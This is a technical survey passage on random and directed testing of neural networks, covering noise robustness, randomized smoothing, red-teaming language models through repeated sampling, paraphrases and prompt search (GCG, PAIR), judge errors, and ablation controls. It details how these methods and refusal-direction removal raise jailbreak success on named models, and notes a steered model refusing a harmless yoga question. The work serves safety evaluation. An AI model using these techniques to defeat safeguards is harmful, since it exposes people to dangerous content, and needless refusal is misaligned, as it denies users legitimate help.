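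Ford and colleagues' measurements mostly support their argument. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which 1% of draws caused errors, then used PGD to look for the error nearest to the clean image. Across several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell near the line for a flat boundary. They also took 1,000 noisy versions of each image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each one. The median distances to an error were close to the maximum the inequality allows, so nobody could make these networks much more robust around noisy images without lowering their error rate in noise.

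One of their examples shows that the prediction can be far off for a single image. Noise with a typical length of 31 made an ImageNet network label a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of draws. The flat-boundary formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for a poodle error.

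In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors clustered near the true dividing line between the classes, where people also find the images hard, but adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. This counts against treating adversarial errors as ordinary test errors, though Ford and colleagues' claim is about errors on noisy inputs. Training with Gaussian noise removed around 90% of the adversarial errors, as one would expect if noise reaches much of the region where those errors lie.

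### What a clean noise test leaves open

The formula is most useful when noise causes errors. A test that finds no errors supports a much weaker conclusion. By the rule of three, a million random draws without an error put the error rate below 3 in a million with 95% confidence. If the boundary is flat, it must then be at least $4.5\sigma$ away, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.000003)$ is about −4.5. For a 224 by 224 colour image, each draw has a length of about $388\sigma$, so a change in a chosen direction could still cause an error at about 1/86 of that length.

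| Clean draws | Upper limit on the error rate | Closest flat boundary still possible | Length of a draw relative to that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | $2.7\sigma$ | 141 times |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | $4.5\sigma$ | 86 times |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | $5.8\sigma$ | 67 times |
| 1 trillion | 3 in 1 trillion | $6.9\sigma$ | 56 times |

Each thousandfold increase in draws adds less than $2\sigma$ to the distance that can be ruled out, and the gain shrinks each time. Ruling out a flat boundary nearer than $10\sigma$ would take about $4 \times 10^{23}$ clean draws. Stronger noise helps more, because doubling $\sigma$ doubles every distance in the third column. Eventually, though, the noise spoils the image and causes the model to fail.

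These distances all assume a flat boundary. A narrow spike of errors could reach almost to the clean image and still occupy too little of the space for noise to hit it. So if the boundary's shape is unknown, a noise test that finds no errors doesn't guarantee any minimum distance to the nearest error.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* removes the assumption by changing the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard form of the guarantee in 2019. The smoothed model $g$ adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original model $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If $f$ gives class $A$ with probability $p_A$ above one half, then $g$ also answers $A$ for every input within

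$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

of the original one.

An attacker who moves the input by $\delta$ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The move does the most damage when $f$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. In that case the probability of $A$ falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $R$. For any other shape of boundary the probability falls by the same amount or less, so the vote still goes to $A$.

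Suppose a million noisy copies all receive the answer $A$. Then $p_A$ is at least 0.999997 with 95% confidence, and $R$ is $4.5\sigma$. The number is the same as in the table above, but here it is a guarantee against every change up to that length, including those an attacker chooses with full knowledge of the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes the method as certifying "only in probabilistic terms" because the guarantee depends on that confidence level.

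The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, $g$. A developer who certifies $g$ but releases $f$ because it runs faster has no guarantee for the released model. Running $g$ properly takes many passes through the network for each answer, and $f$ must be accurate in heavy noise for the vote to be right, which is hard to achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of scale 0.15 and reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. The ordinary network scored 95% on clean test images.

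### Reaching rare errors in stages

A tester who suspects that the error rate is far too small to estimate by naive sampling can estimate it with *multilevel splitting*. The method dates from 1951, and Webb and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2019. It requires a score for how close each noisy image is to causing an error. This is usually the model's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the right class. The difference is negative while the model is right and reaches zero at an error.

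The tester begins with, say, 1,000 noisy copies of an image and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among these becomes the first level. Next, the tester duplicates the survivors to restore the number to 1,000 and gives each copy a series of small random moves, rejecting any that would take it back below the level. The rules for accepting moves ensure that the points end up distributed like ordinary noise that happens to lie above that level. The tester again keeps the top tenth, sets a higher level, and continues until the level reaches zero. The error rate is the product of the shares that survived each stage:

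$$\mu = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_K.$$

If a tenth of the copies survive each stage, estimating an error rate of one in a trillion takes about twelve stages. With 100 moves per copy at each stage, the run needs about a million passes through the model, while naive sampling would need trillions to see a single error with any confidence. Reaching a flat boundary $10\sigma$ away, which the clean test could not do, takes about 23 stages.

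The method still relies on the score to find errors. If the score rises early on the way to one failure region but only near the end on the way to another, the early stages will discard the points that would have led to the second. The estimate will then be too low, and nothing in the output will show it. Making too few random moves causes a similar problem because the copies stay close to the few points they came from. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists later variants, including one that uses gradients to guide the moves. Nearly all of the 15 papers it lists on estimating such rates concern image classifiers.

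### Noise robustness and worst-case robustness compared

Researchers disagree about when probabilistic robustness, the chance of a correct answer under random changes, is enough. Zhao considers it the more practical measure in benign settings, where keeping the risk below an acceptable level is sufficient, and associates worst-case measures with security. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly argues that training a model to withstand every possible change is too conservative, and that training it to withstand most changes reduces accuracy less.

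Random changes do find failures when they imitate real faults. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested a network that was 90.7% accurate at identifying tissue types in images of colorectal samples. Under random motion blur, its probability of keeping the right answer was only 40.2%. A hospital would learn more from that test than from a gradient attack, because scanners produce blur.

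PRBench is the widest comparison of training methods, with 229 networks on seven image collections. Its results for one network design on CIFAR-10 are typical. The noise columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and the AutoAttack column covers all test images.

| Training | Correct on clean images | Stays correct, noise up to 0.03 | Stays correct, noise up to 0.12 | Correct under AutoAttack |
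|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| On the worst noise draws (CVaR) | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The ordinary network would pass a test with mild noise but fail on every image under attack. Training with noise improves the noise scores but doesn't help against AutoAttack, while adversarial training improves both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise largely comes with adversarial training, but that training with noise does not bring robustness to attacks. They suggest that developers may have little need for separate methods aimed at noise.

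That conclusion depends partly on how performance under noise is scored. Multiplying a network's clean accuracy by the share of those correctly classified images that stay correct under noise gives the share of all images it gets right both with and without noise. For noise up to 0.03, the ordinary network scores 92.6% and the adversarially trained one 83.5%. For noise up to 0.12, the figures are 44.6% and 79.5%. The ordinary network is therefore better for a user who will encounter only mild random noise, and the adversarially trained one is better when the noise is strong or somebody is attacking.

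Training aimed at noise has also improved since PRBench. Probabilistic adversarial training generates adversarial examples and then gives the most extreme ones less weight. On the same network design and image collection, at the strongest noise setting, it kept 80.6% of answers correct, compared with 77.0% for standard adversarial training. Under a PGD attack, the figures were 32.5% and 45.8%. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how likely an attack is.

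*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* connects the two measures. Its method trains a small network to produce the noise distribution that causes the most errors, within a set family and limit, instead of fixing the noise in advance. The paper proves that the resulting score is at least the worst-case score and at most the score for any fixed noise in the family. On one CIFAR-10 network, with pixel values allowed to move by up to 16/255, uniform noise left 97.2% of answers correct, learned noise 76.3% and AutoAttack none. If the family includes distributions that put all their probability on a single change, the learned score equals the worst-case score, because choosing the distribution then amounts to choosing the attack.

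## Red-teaming with random prompts and repeated sampling

Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave before its users run into the problem. The usual test sends a language model a set of harmful requests and counts how many it answers instead of refusing. Most benchmarks draw one answer per prompt, so the result mixes chance in the choice of prompts with chance in the model's answers.

A test that samples one answer per prompt estimates the average query risk over the prompts but gives no information about how that risk is spread among them. Suppose model A always answers the same 1% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, while model B answers every harmful request 1% of the time. In a test of 1,000 requests with one answer each, both fail about ten times. If the tester repeats each request 100 times, model A still fails on about ten requests, but model B fails at least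 once on about 634. Someone who wants a harmful answer from model B can get one by repeating the request enough times.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured the effect on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, none of them worded to get past a model's safeguards. They took one greedy answer per request from each of five safety-trained models, then drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers that scored 0.75 or more as harmful.

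| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column roughly counts the requests whose query risk is at least 1 in 10,000, since a request at that level has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. It does not show the chance that a user gets a harmful answer. Whether the risk matters depends on how often people ask. One user who asks once will nearly always get a refusal from Llama-3.1-8B, while a program that resends the same request all night will probably get a harmful answer.

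Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B fails on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 answers it fails on more. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal under a prompt-search attack. With one answer per request, the attack succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 32% to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers, it succeeded on 73% and 65%.

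Testers miss failures mainly because they draw only one answer per prompt, not because they use greedy decoding. Across all their experiments, Beyer and colleagues found harmful content in 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of single random answers, a difference that chance could explain.

### Ordinary changes of wording

Varying the prompt can matter more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to paraphrase each of 309 requests 25 times, without telling it to make them more persuasive or harder to refuse. They estimated the query risk of every version with their importance-sampling method, which a later section explains.

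Rewording a request often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risk for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. For Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A tester who tried only the original wording, even 10,000 times, would probably have recorded both models as safe on this request.

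Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect if the estimates are noisy. The team therefore checked a subset of 100 requests by plain sampling, with 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures confirm that the differences are real, though they leave out the work of finding the worst paraphrase.

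### More prompts or more answers?

Suppose a tester can afford a fixed number of answers and wants to see at least one failure. With $N$ random wordings of a request and $M$ answers to each, the chance of seeing none is

$$\Pr[\text{no failures}] = \Big(\mathbb{E}_c\big[(1-Q(c))^M\big]\Big)^N,$$

where the average runs over the possible wordings $c$. Because $(1-Q)^M$ is a convex function of $Q$, its average is at least as large as $(1-\mathbb{E}[Q])^M$. For a fixed total $NM$, the chance of missing every failure is therefore lowest when $M = 1$. Answers to the same wording share its luck, good or bad.

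If one wording in ten has a query risk of 10% and the others have none, 100 answers can give very different results:

| How the tester spends 100 answers | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 wordings, 1 answer each | 63% |
| 10 wordings, 10 answers each | 49% |
| 1 wording, 100 answers | 10% |

However, a new prompt can take more compute than another answer to an old one, because the model must process each new prompt but can reuse that work for further answers. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) calculates the best split between new prompts and repeated answers for an attack that it fitted to data. If processing a prompt takes a tenth as much compute as generating an answer, the optimum is about 1.3 answers per prompt. It rises to 4.3 if the two take equal compute, and to 9.1 if the prompt takes four times as much. Sampling many answers per prompt also makes sense when an expert writes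 the prompts by hand, since each new prompt then takes more work.

The kind of variation can matter far more than the amount. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares two ways of varying each request over 100 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B with an added defence. Random changes to individual characters raised the attack success rate by 3 percentage points over a single attempt, while a different kind of variation raised it from 4.7% to 67.0%. Testers who saw no failures in 100 attempts with random character changes would have learned almost nothing about how the defence handles other changes.

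A tester who doesn't know in advance which kind of prompt change will work can use a *bandit algorithm*, which tries the changes that have succeeded so far more often but still tries the others occasionally. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), choosing among known prompt changes this way beat choosing uniformly. It also protects against misleading early results. In one ordering of requests given in the paper, a tester who tried every change on the first few requests and then used only the most successful one would have picked an inferior change.

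### Measuring whether the prompts are varied

A large prompt set may contain little variety, as the correction for prompt families in an earlier section showed. Software engineers address a related problem by measuring *coverage*, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Neuron coverage is the corresponding measure for a neural network, based on which units the test inputs activate. In a language model, almost any new text activates new units, whether or not it is relevant to safety.

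In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage along a few directions instead. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model, record its activations in the middle layers, and find the 64 directions along which those activations vary most. They then score a test set by how many of these directions it activates, how strongly, and in what combinations.

To check the measure, the team added different kinds of prompts to sets from the SorryBench and ORBench benchmarks and averaged the results over three models. The first figure in each cell is for SorryBench.

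| Prompts added | Rise in neuron coverage | Rise in RACC coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 21.6%, 43.3% | 0.8%, 2.7% |
| Paraphrases of prompts already in the set | 7.8%, 21.7% | 1.7%, 6.7% |
| More harmful requests | 8.8%, 7.9% | 5.8%, 11.0% |
| Prompts that had already broken the model | 9.6%, 12.9% | 7.7%, 17.9% |

A tester could therefore raise neuron coverage most by adding prompts that test nothing. In a test of prompt selection, half the candidates in a SorryBench pool were harmless or duplicated. Selecting half the pool using RACC's combined score found 70% of the useful prompts, while using neuron coverage found 25%. Random selection would be expected to find 50%.

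The measure depends on the 100 prompts that define its directions. When Wei and colleagues drew those prompts from two categories of harm, test sets from two other categories scored about 25% lower than test sets from the same two. So a type of harm that nobody thought to include will count for less. High coverage also means only that the prompts are varied, and a model can still pass or fail them.

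### Drawing more varied answers

When a tester samples a safety-trained model many times on one harmful prompt, most of the answers are refusals that closely resemble one another, so much of the computation goes into repetition. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, reduce this waste by discarding repetitive answers before the model finishes them. In the version that returns 64 answers, the procedure is:

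1. Generate the first 64 tokens of 1,024 answers.
2. Keep 256 of them, chosen to be likely under the model and different from one another in meaning.
3. Extend these by 64 tokens and keep 64 by the same rule.
4. Complete the remaining 64.

The method measures differences in meaning using the model's own activations rather than a judge, so it doesn't inherit a judge's blind spots. But it assumes that harmful answers differ enough in meaning from refusals to survive the pruning. The team's maps of 1,024 answers to each of several prompts mostly support this, though some harmful and harmless answers overlap.

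On four models and four sets of 100 requests, the method found at least one harmful answer for an average of 96% of requests, compared with 70% for 64 plain samples. With only 16 answers returned, the averages were 83% and 45%.

These comparisons match the number of finished answers, which is the relevant measure if people have to read them, but not the amount of computation. The 64-answer version generates about 106,500 tokens per request, equivalent to 208 complete answers of 512 tokens. A fairer comparison on computation is with 1,024 plain samples, which also found a harmful answer for about 96% of requests. In the reported timings, the diversity method took 8% to 29% as long as generating those samples.

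The extra variety also helped repair a model. Hajra and colleagues trained copies of one model to avoid the harmful answers that each method had found, then tested each copy with 64 plain samples per request. The original model failed on 75% of requests, the copy trained on plain samples failed on 36%, and the copy trained on diverse samples failed on 24%.

### Enumerating the likely answers

Sampling can draw the same refusal hundreds of times. A systematic search can avoid this by treating the possible answers as a tree, with a branch for each next token, and following each path only once. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) built such a search in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. It first draws ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it explores the tree, trying continuations from each partial answer and going first to the branches that a judge scores as most promising. It ignores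 any answer whose probability falls below a threshold.

With the same number of tokens, the search beat plain sampling on all eight models tested, but by very different margins. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search found harmful answers to 31 of 128 harmful prompts, while sampling found them for 15. The counts were 17 and 14 on the 70-billion-parameter version, and 44 and 41 on Gemma 3. Differences of three prompts are too small to show much.

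Unlike sampling, enumeration can in principle finish and so establish that no harmful answer above the threshold exists, as far as the judge can tell. In practice, it rarely finished on the smaller Llama. After ten minutes per prompt, the search was still incomplete for 89 of the 128 prompts, and it had cleared only eight. On the larger Llama, it cleared 58.

Lin and colleagues set the threshold at one ten-thousandth of the likelihood of a typical answer of the same length. They describe this as covering failures that may appear once in 10,000 answers, but that doesn't follow. Any particular long answer is extremely improbable, so a text just above the threshold may never appear in practice. Query risk is the total probability of all harmful answers, whereas this search looks for a single harmful answer that is likely enough to pass the threshold.

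The search's results depended strongly on how the software picks tokens. Under *top-p* sampling, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If $p$ is 0.9 and the model gives a refusing word 95% of the probability, the software keeps only that word. *Top-k* sampling always keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, however unlikely some of them are. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search found harmful answers to 24% of prompts under the default top-p setting and to more than 90% under top-k, even with $k = 5$. For 30 of the 128 prompts, it found no harmful answers under the default setting but found some under every alternative the team tried.

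### Searching for the prompt

Directed search can also look for a prompt that makes harmful answers more likely. *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradients to guide token swaps, as in the first section, but looks for swaps that make the model more likely to comply. Other methods need no gradients. In one called PAIR, a second language model reads the target's answers and revises the request.

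Searching for a prompt takes far more computation than sampling another answer. Beyer and colleagues calculated that one GCG step needs about as much computation as sampling 92 more answers of 256 tokens each. A PAIR step equals 35 answers, and a step of REINFORCE-GCG, a GCG variant that learns from a judge's scores, equals 392. A 250-step GCG run therefore uses as much computation as about 23,000 answers, yet testers have usually sampled only one answer at the end.

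Beyer and colleagues studied how to divide a computation budget between searching for prompts and sampling answers. They ran five search methods against four models on 100 harmful requests, saved the prompts from every step, and sampled many answers to each. Moving computation from search to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, or matched the usual method's results with as little as a hundredth of the computation. Sampling 100 to 200 answers per prompt worked best for matching those results, and sampling more worked better for reaching higher levels of harm.

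They also found that only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced prompts that worked better than the ones they started from. A method that tries a new prompt and samples a new answer at every step gets many chances to succeed even if its prompts never improve, so its success is not good evidence that directed search helps. Where search did help, it mainly made refusals rarer and usually did little to make the remaining answers more harmful.

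The next table shows how much the two GCG methods added. The plain samples are answers to the unchanged request, and all random answers were drawn at temperature 0.7.

| Model | 1,000 plain samples | GCG, 50 answers | REINFORCE-GCG, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 45% | 73% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 65% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 9% | 37% | 54% |

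The last two models have extra defences. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful answers, and "deep" alignment trains the model to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG used about 23 times as much computation as plain sampling and raised the success rate by four percentage points. Repeated sampling could also have found most of the failures GCG found. On the deeply aligned Llama 2, plain sampling succeeded on 2% of requests after 10 answers, 4% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. If the rate kept roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in answers, 23,000 answers would succeed on about a quarter of the requests, well below GCG's 37%. On this model, GCG found failures that sampling would probably have missed with the same amount of computation.

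Random variation works better on text than the geometry in the earlier sections might suggest, because many models have a small chance of failing on a large share of requests, and that chance varies widely between ordinary wordings. A larger random test will find such failures. In another example, from Hajra and colleagues, GCG with a single answer succeeded on 48% of AdvBench requests on Qwen2.5-7B, and four other prompt searches succeeded on 15% to 29%. Drawing sixteen samples without any prompt search succeeded on 49% in less time.

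In the same paper, plain sampling often missed harmful answers from Qwen3-32B. With 64 samples per AdvBench request, it found harmful answers for 15% of requests, and with 1,024 samples for only 56%. After one small, well-known change to the prompt, 64 samples found them for 99%. The greedy answer to the changed prompt was harmful for only 64% of requests, so a tester who changed the prompt but checked only the greedy answer would still have missed about a third of the failures. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran their enumeration on prompts produced by earlier attacks. On Qwen 3, the greedy answer was harmful for 13% of these prompts, and the enumeration found a harmful answer for 47%.

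The ranking of attacks can also depend on the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that one method can beat another on the first attempt and lose to it after many, because their success rates grow at different speeds. A comparison between random and directed tests therefore needs to include the number of answers sampled with each method and the amount of computation used.

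### When the judge is wrong

All these results rely on a judge model to decide which answers are harmful, and its mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, $s$ the share of them that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged answers that are really harmful, called the judge's *precision*, is

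$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

Take a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000:

| True share of harmful answers | Share of flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |

Counting requests with *at least one* harmful answer makes the problem worse. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each. Angell and colleagues reported a similar figure for Qwen2.5-7B in their experiment.

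The paper's data suggest that the judge's false alarms don't explain most of the 74% observed for Llama-3.1-8B. The same judge flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of the requests sent to Olmo-3-7B. Even if all those flags were mistakes, an error rate spread evenly over the requests would be only about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms alone would give Llama-3.1-8B a figure of about 18%. This evidence is not conclusive, because the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's. A half-compliant answer with no useful content is easier to misjudge than a flat refusal.

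Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 answers that their judge had flagged as harmful. The checkers agreed with the judge on 59% of the flagged greedy answers, and on 54% of the answers that were the only one flagged among many to the same request. Beyer and colleagues argue that the judge's errors affect repeated sampling less than single-answer tests, because most requests that fail have several flagged answers and at least one is likely to be a true failure. Correcting for these errors lowers GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 answers only from 65% to 62%.

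That correction assumes the judge's mistakes on different answers are independent. If the judge misclassifies a certain kind of answer and the model gives that kind of answer repeatedly, ten flags may all come from the same mistake. The published corrections for single answers also look too small. Multiplying a success rate of 32% by a precision of 59% gives 19%, but the corrected table gives 25%.

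The threshold for counting an answer as harmful also affects the results. Beyer and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5, which excluded many compliant but useless answers that scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Angell and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers failed on 16% of requests in one study and 1.6% in the other. The studies also used different requests, so the threshold may explain only part of the gap, and the two rates can't be compared directly.

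When failures are rare, the judge flags few enough answers for people to read. Sampling 313 requests 10,000 times each gives 3.13 million answers. A judge that wrongly flags one in 100,000 would add about 31 false alarms, which a person could read in an afternoon. Harmful answers that the judge missed are much harder to find, because a random sample of the millions of unflagged answers would rarely contain any.

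## Using random ablation to check an explanation of a model

Interpretability researchers often trace a behaviour to one part of a language model, such as an attention head or a direction in the residual stream. They check the explanation by removing that part and, as a control, separately removing a random part of the same kind. If only the first removal changes the behaviour, the effect is specific to the chosen part, though other parts may matter too.

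### What replaces the missing part

A model can't run with a component's value missing, so "removing" the component means replacing that value with another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the common replacements on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token's vector at a time) and measured how much the output differed from the intact model's. The last column of the table gives that difference for the median component, as a multiple of the difference under optimal ablation.

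| Type of ablation | Replacement value | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 9.0 |
| Mean | The component's average over the task's inputs | 3.0 |
| Resample | Its value on another input, drawn at random | 5.6 |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input with the key detail changed (here, the names) | 1.1 |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the output least | 1 |

The results differ because a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes what the component knew about the input, and it may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Resampling a head's value from a sentence about Tom and Anna removes Mary and John but may also put Tom and Anna in their place. Optimal ablation keeps the second kind of harm small by choosing the constant

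$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L(M_a(x),\, M(x))\,\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. In practice, gradient descent finds an approximate $a^*$, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and a mixture can't beat the best one.

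Directional ablation as the first section gave it, $h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$, is a form of zero ablation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a version that sets the component along $d$ to its average instead:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu)\cdot d\big)\,d,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. The two differ when activations have a large average component along $d$. The first version then shifts every activation by roughly that amount, even on inputs that have nothing to do with the concept.

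### The refusal direction and a newer case

The best-known use of directional ablation is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that worked best on separate validation instructions.

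The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed at every layer and token, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction increased refusals, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. In a separate test on 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B, but only from 0% to 22.6% for Llama-2 7B. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction and also left out Llama-2's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message, the rate was 79.9%. The effect of one direction can therefore depend on the rest of the prompt.

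A more recent experiment includes a random arm. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests with a mildly inappropriate tone or emphasis, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. On 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali fitted a direction on half of the requests by subtracting the average activation before an answer from the average before a clarifying question. He removed this direction at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the experiment.

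| Clarifying questions, out of 50 | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

The two fitted directions had a cosine of 0.82, so both halves of the data led to nearly the same direction. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to the behaviour. The direction doesn't account for all of the behaviour, since 9 and 5 clarifying questions remained.

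### Why one random direction is a weak control

The random ablation in that experiment was almost bound to show little effect. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, and the median activation at the layer where Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction has a length of 12.1. The component of that activation along a random direction typically has a length of only $12.1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.13$. Because a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the fitted direction, removing it at one layer moves the activation along the fitted direction by only about $12.1/8192 \approx 0.0015$.

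The same would be true if many other directions mattered. If 100 more affected clarifying questions, removing a random direction would typically move the activation by about 0.015 within the space they span, still far too little to notice. Two random directions, one per split, are also a very small sample. If neither has an effect, the formula behind the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that at most 78% of directions matter.

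Jalal-Kamali points out that the random ablation had an effect, because it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers. But the model used greedy decoding, where a tiny change can alter which of two nearly tied tokens is picked, and so change the rest of the text. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that lower numerical precision alone changed about one in ten of the labels given to their models' answers. Different wording is therefore weak evidence that an ablation removed much.

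Ablating a fitted direction removes much more of the variance in the activations than ablating a random one. Matching the directions' lengths doesn't fix this, because the formula uses only directions of length one. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that fitted directions held 1.6% to 4.8% of the total variance in five sets of representations, while random ones held 0.05% to 0.26% on average.

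### Controls that remove as much

A *covariance-matched* control draws directions from the same distribution of variation as the model's activations. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $z$ a vector of independent bell-curve draws, the control direction is

$$r = \frac{\Sigma^{1/2} z}{\lVert \Sigma^{1/2} z \rVert}.$$

Covariance-matched random directions favour the parts of the space that the model uses most. For example, if 10 of 1,000 dimensions hold half of the variance, ablating a uniformly random direction removes 0.1% of the variance on average, while ablating a covariance-matched one removes more than 2%. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses a simpler version of this control, drawing random directions from the eight dimensions with the most variance.

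Another option is to keep only random directions whose variance is close to that of the fitted direction. Jiang (2026) did this in *Refit the Probe* for directions found by probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a variable from a model's activations. The control directions had a variance within 20% of the probe direction's. Across 32 combinations of model and task, removing them lowered the model's above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%. Where removing the probe direction lowered accuracy more, the amount of variance removed could not explain the difference.

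A *random-difference* control imitates the way the researcher found the direction. Suppose the fitted direction is the average of $n$ differences $d_i$, each between the activations on two paired prompts. The control flips the sign of each difference at random:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\, d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1.$$

A shuffled-label control uses the same prompts and arithmetic but scrambles which prompt in each pair has the behaviour. *SteerCheck* warns that the resulting direction can still point partly along the fitted one. If the difference is identical for every pair, every control is a multiple of the fitted direction, and ablating it has exactly the same effect. More generally, the typical squared cosine between the control and the fitted direction is about equal to the share of a difference's squared length that all the pairs have in common. If that share is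 a fifth, the typical cosine is 0.45, and a real effect may look unspecific because ablating the control removes part of it too. The researcher should report this overlap along with the result.

As controls, Aamir and Bin Adil used fitted directions that had done poorly in validation. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and looked for a direction linked to giving in. Their validation test measured how well a direction separated the two outcomes on questions not used to fit it. In Qwen2.5-7B the direction passed clearly, and removing it cut the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. Removing a direction that had failed in a smaller Qwen model, or one that had barely passed in Llama-3.1-8B, had no detectable effect. The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the controls were in different models and the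 95% intervals for the successful and failed directions overlap substantially. The first runs from a cut of 1.2 points to a cut of 8.3, and the second from a cut of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1.

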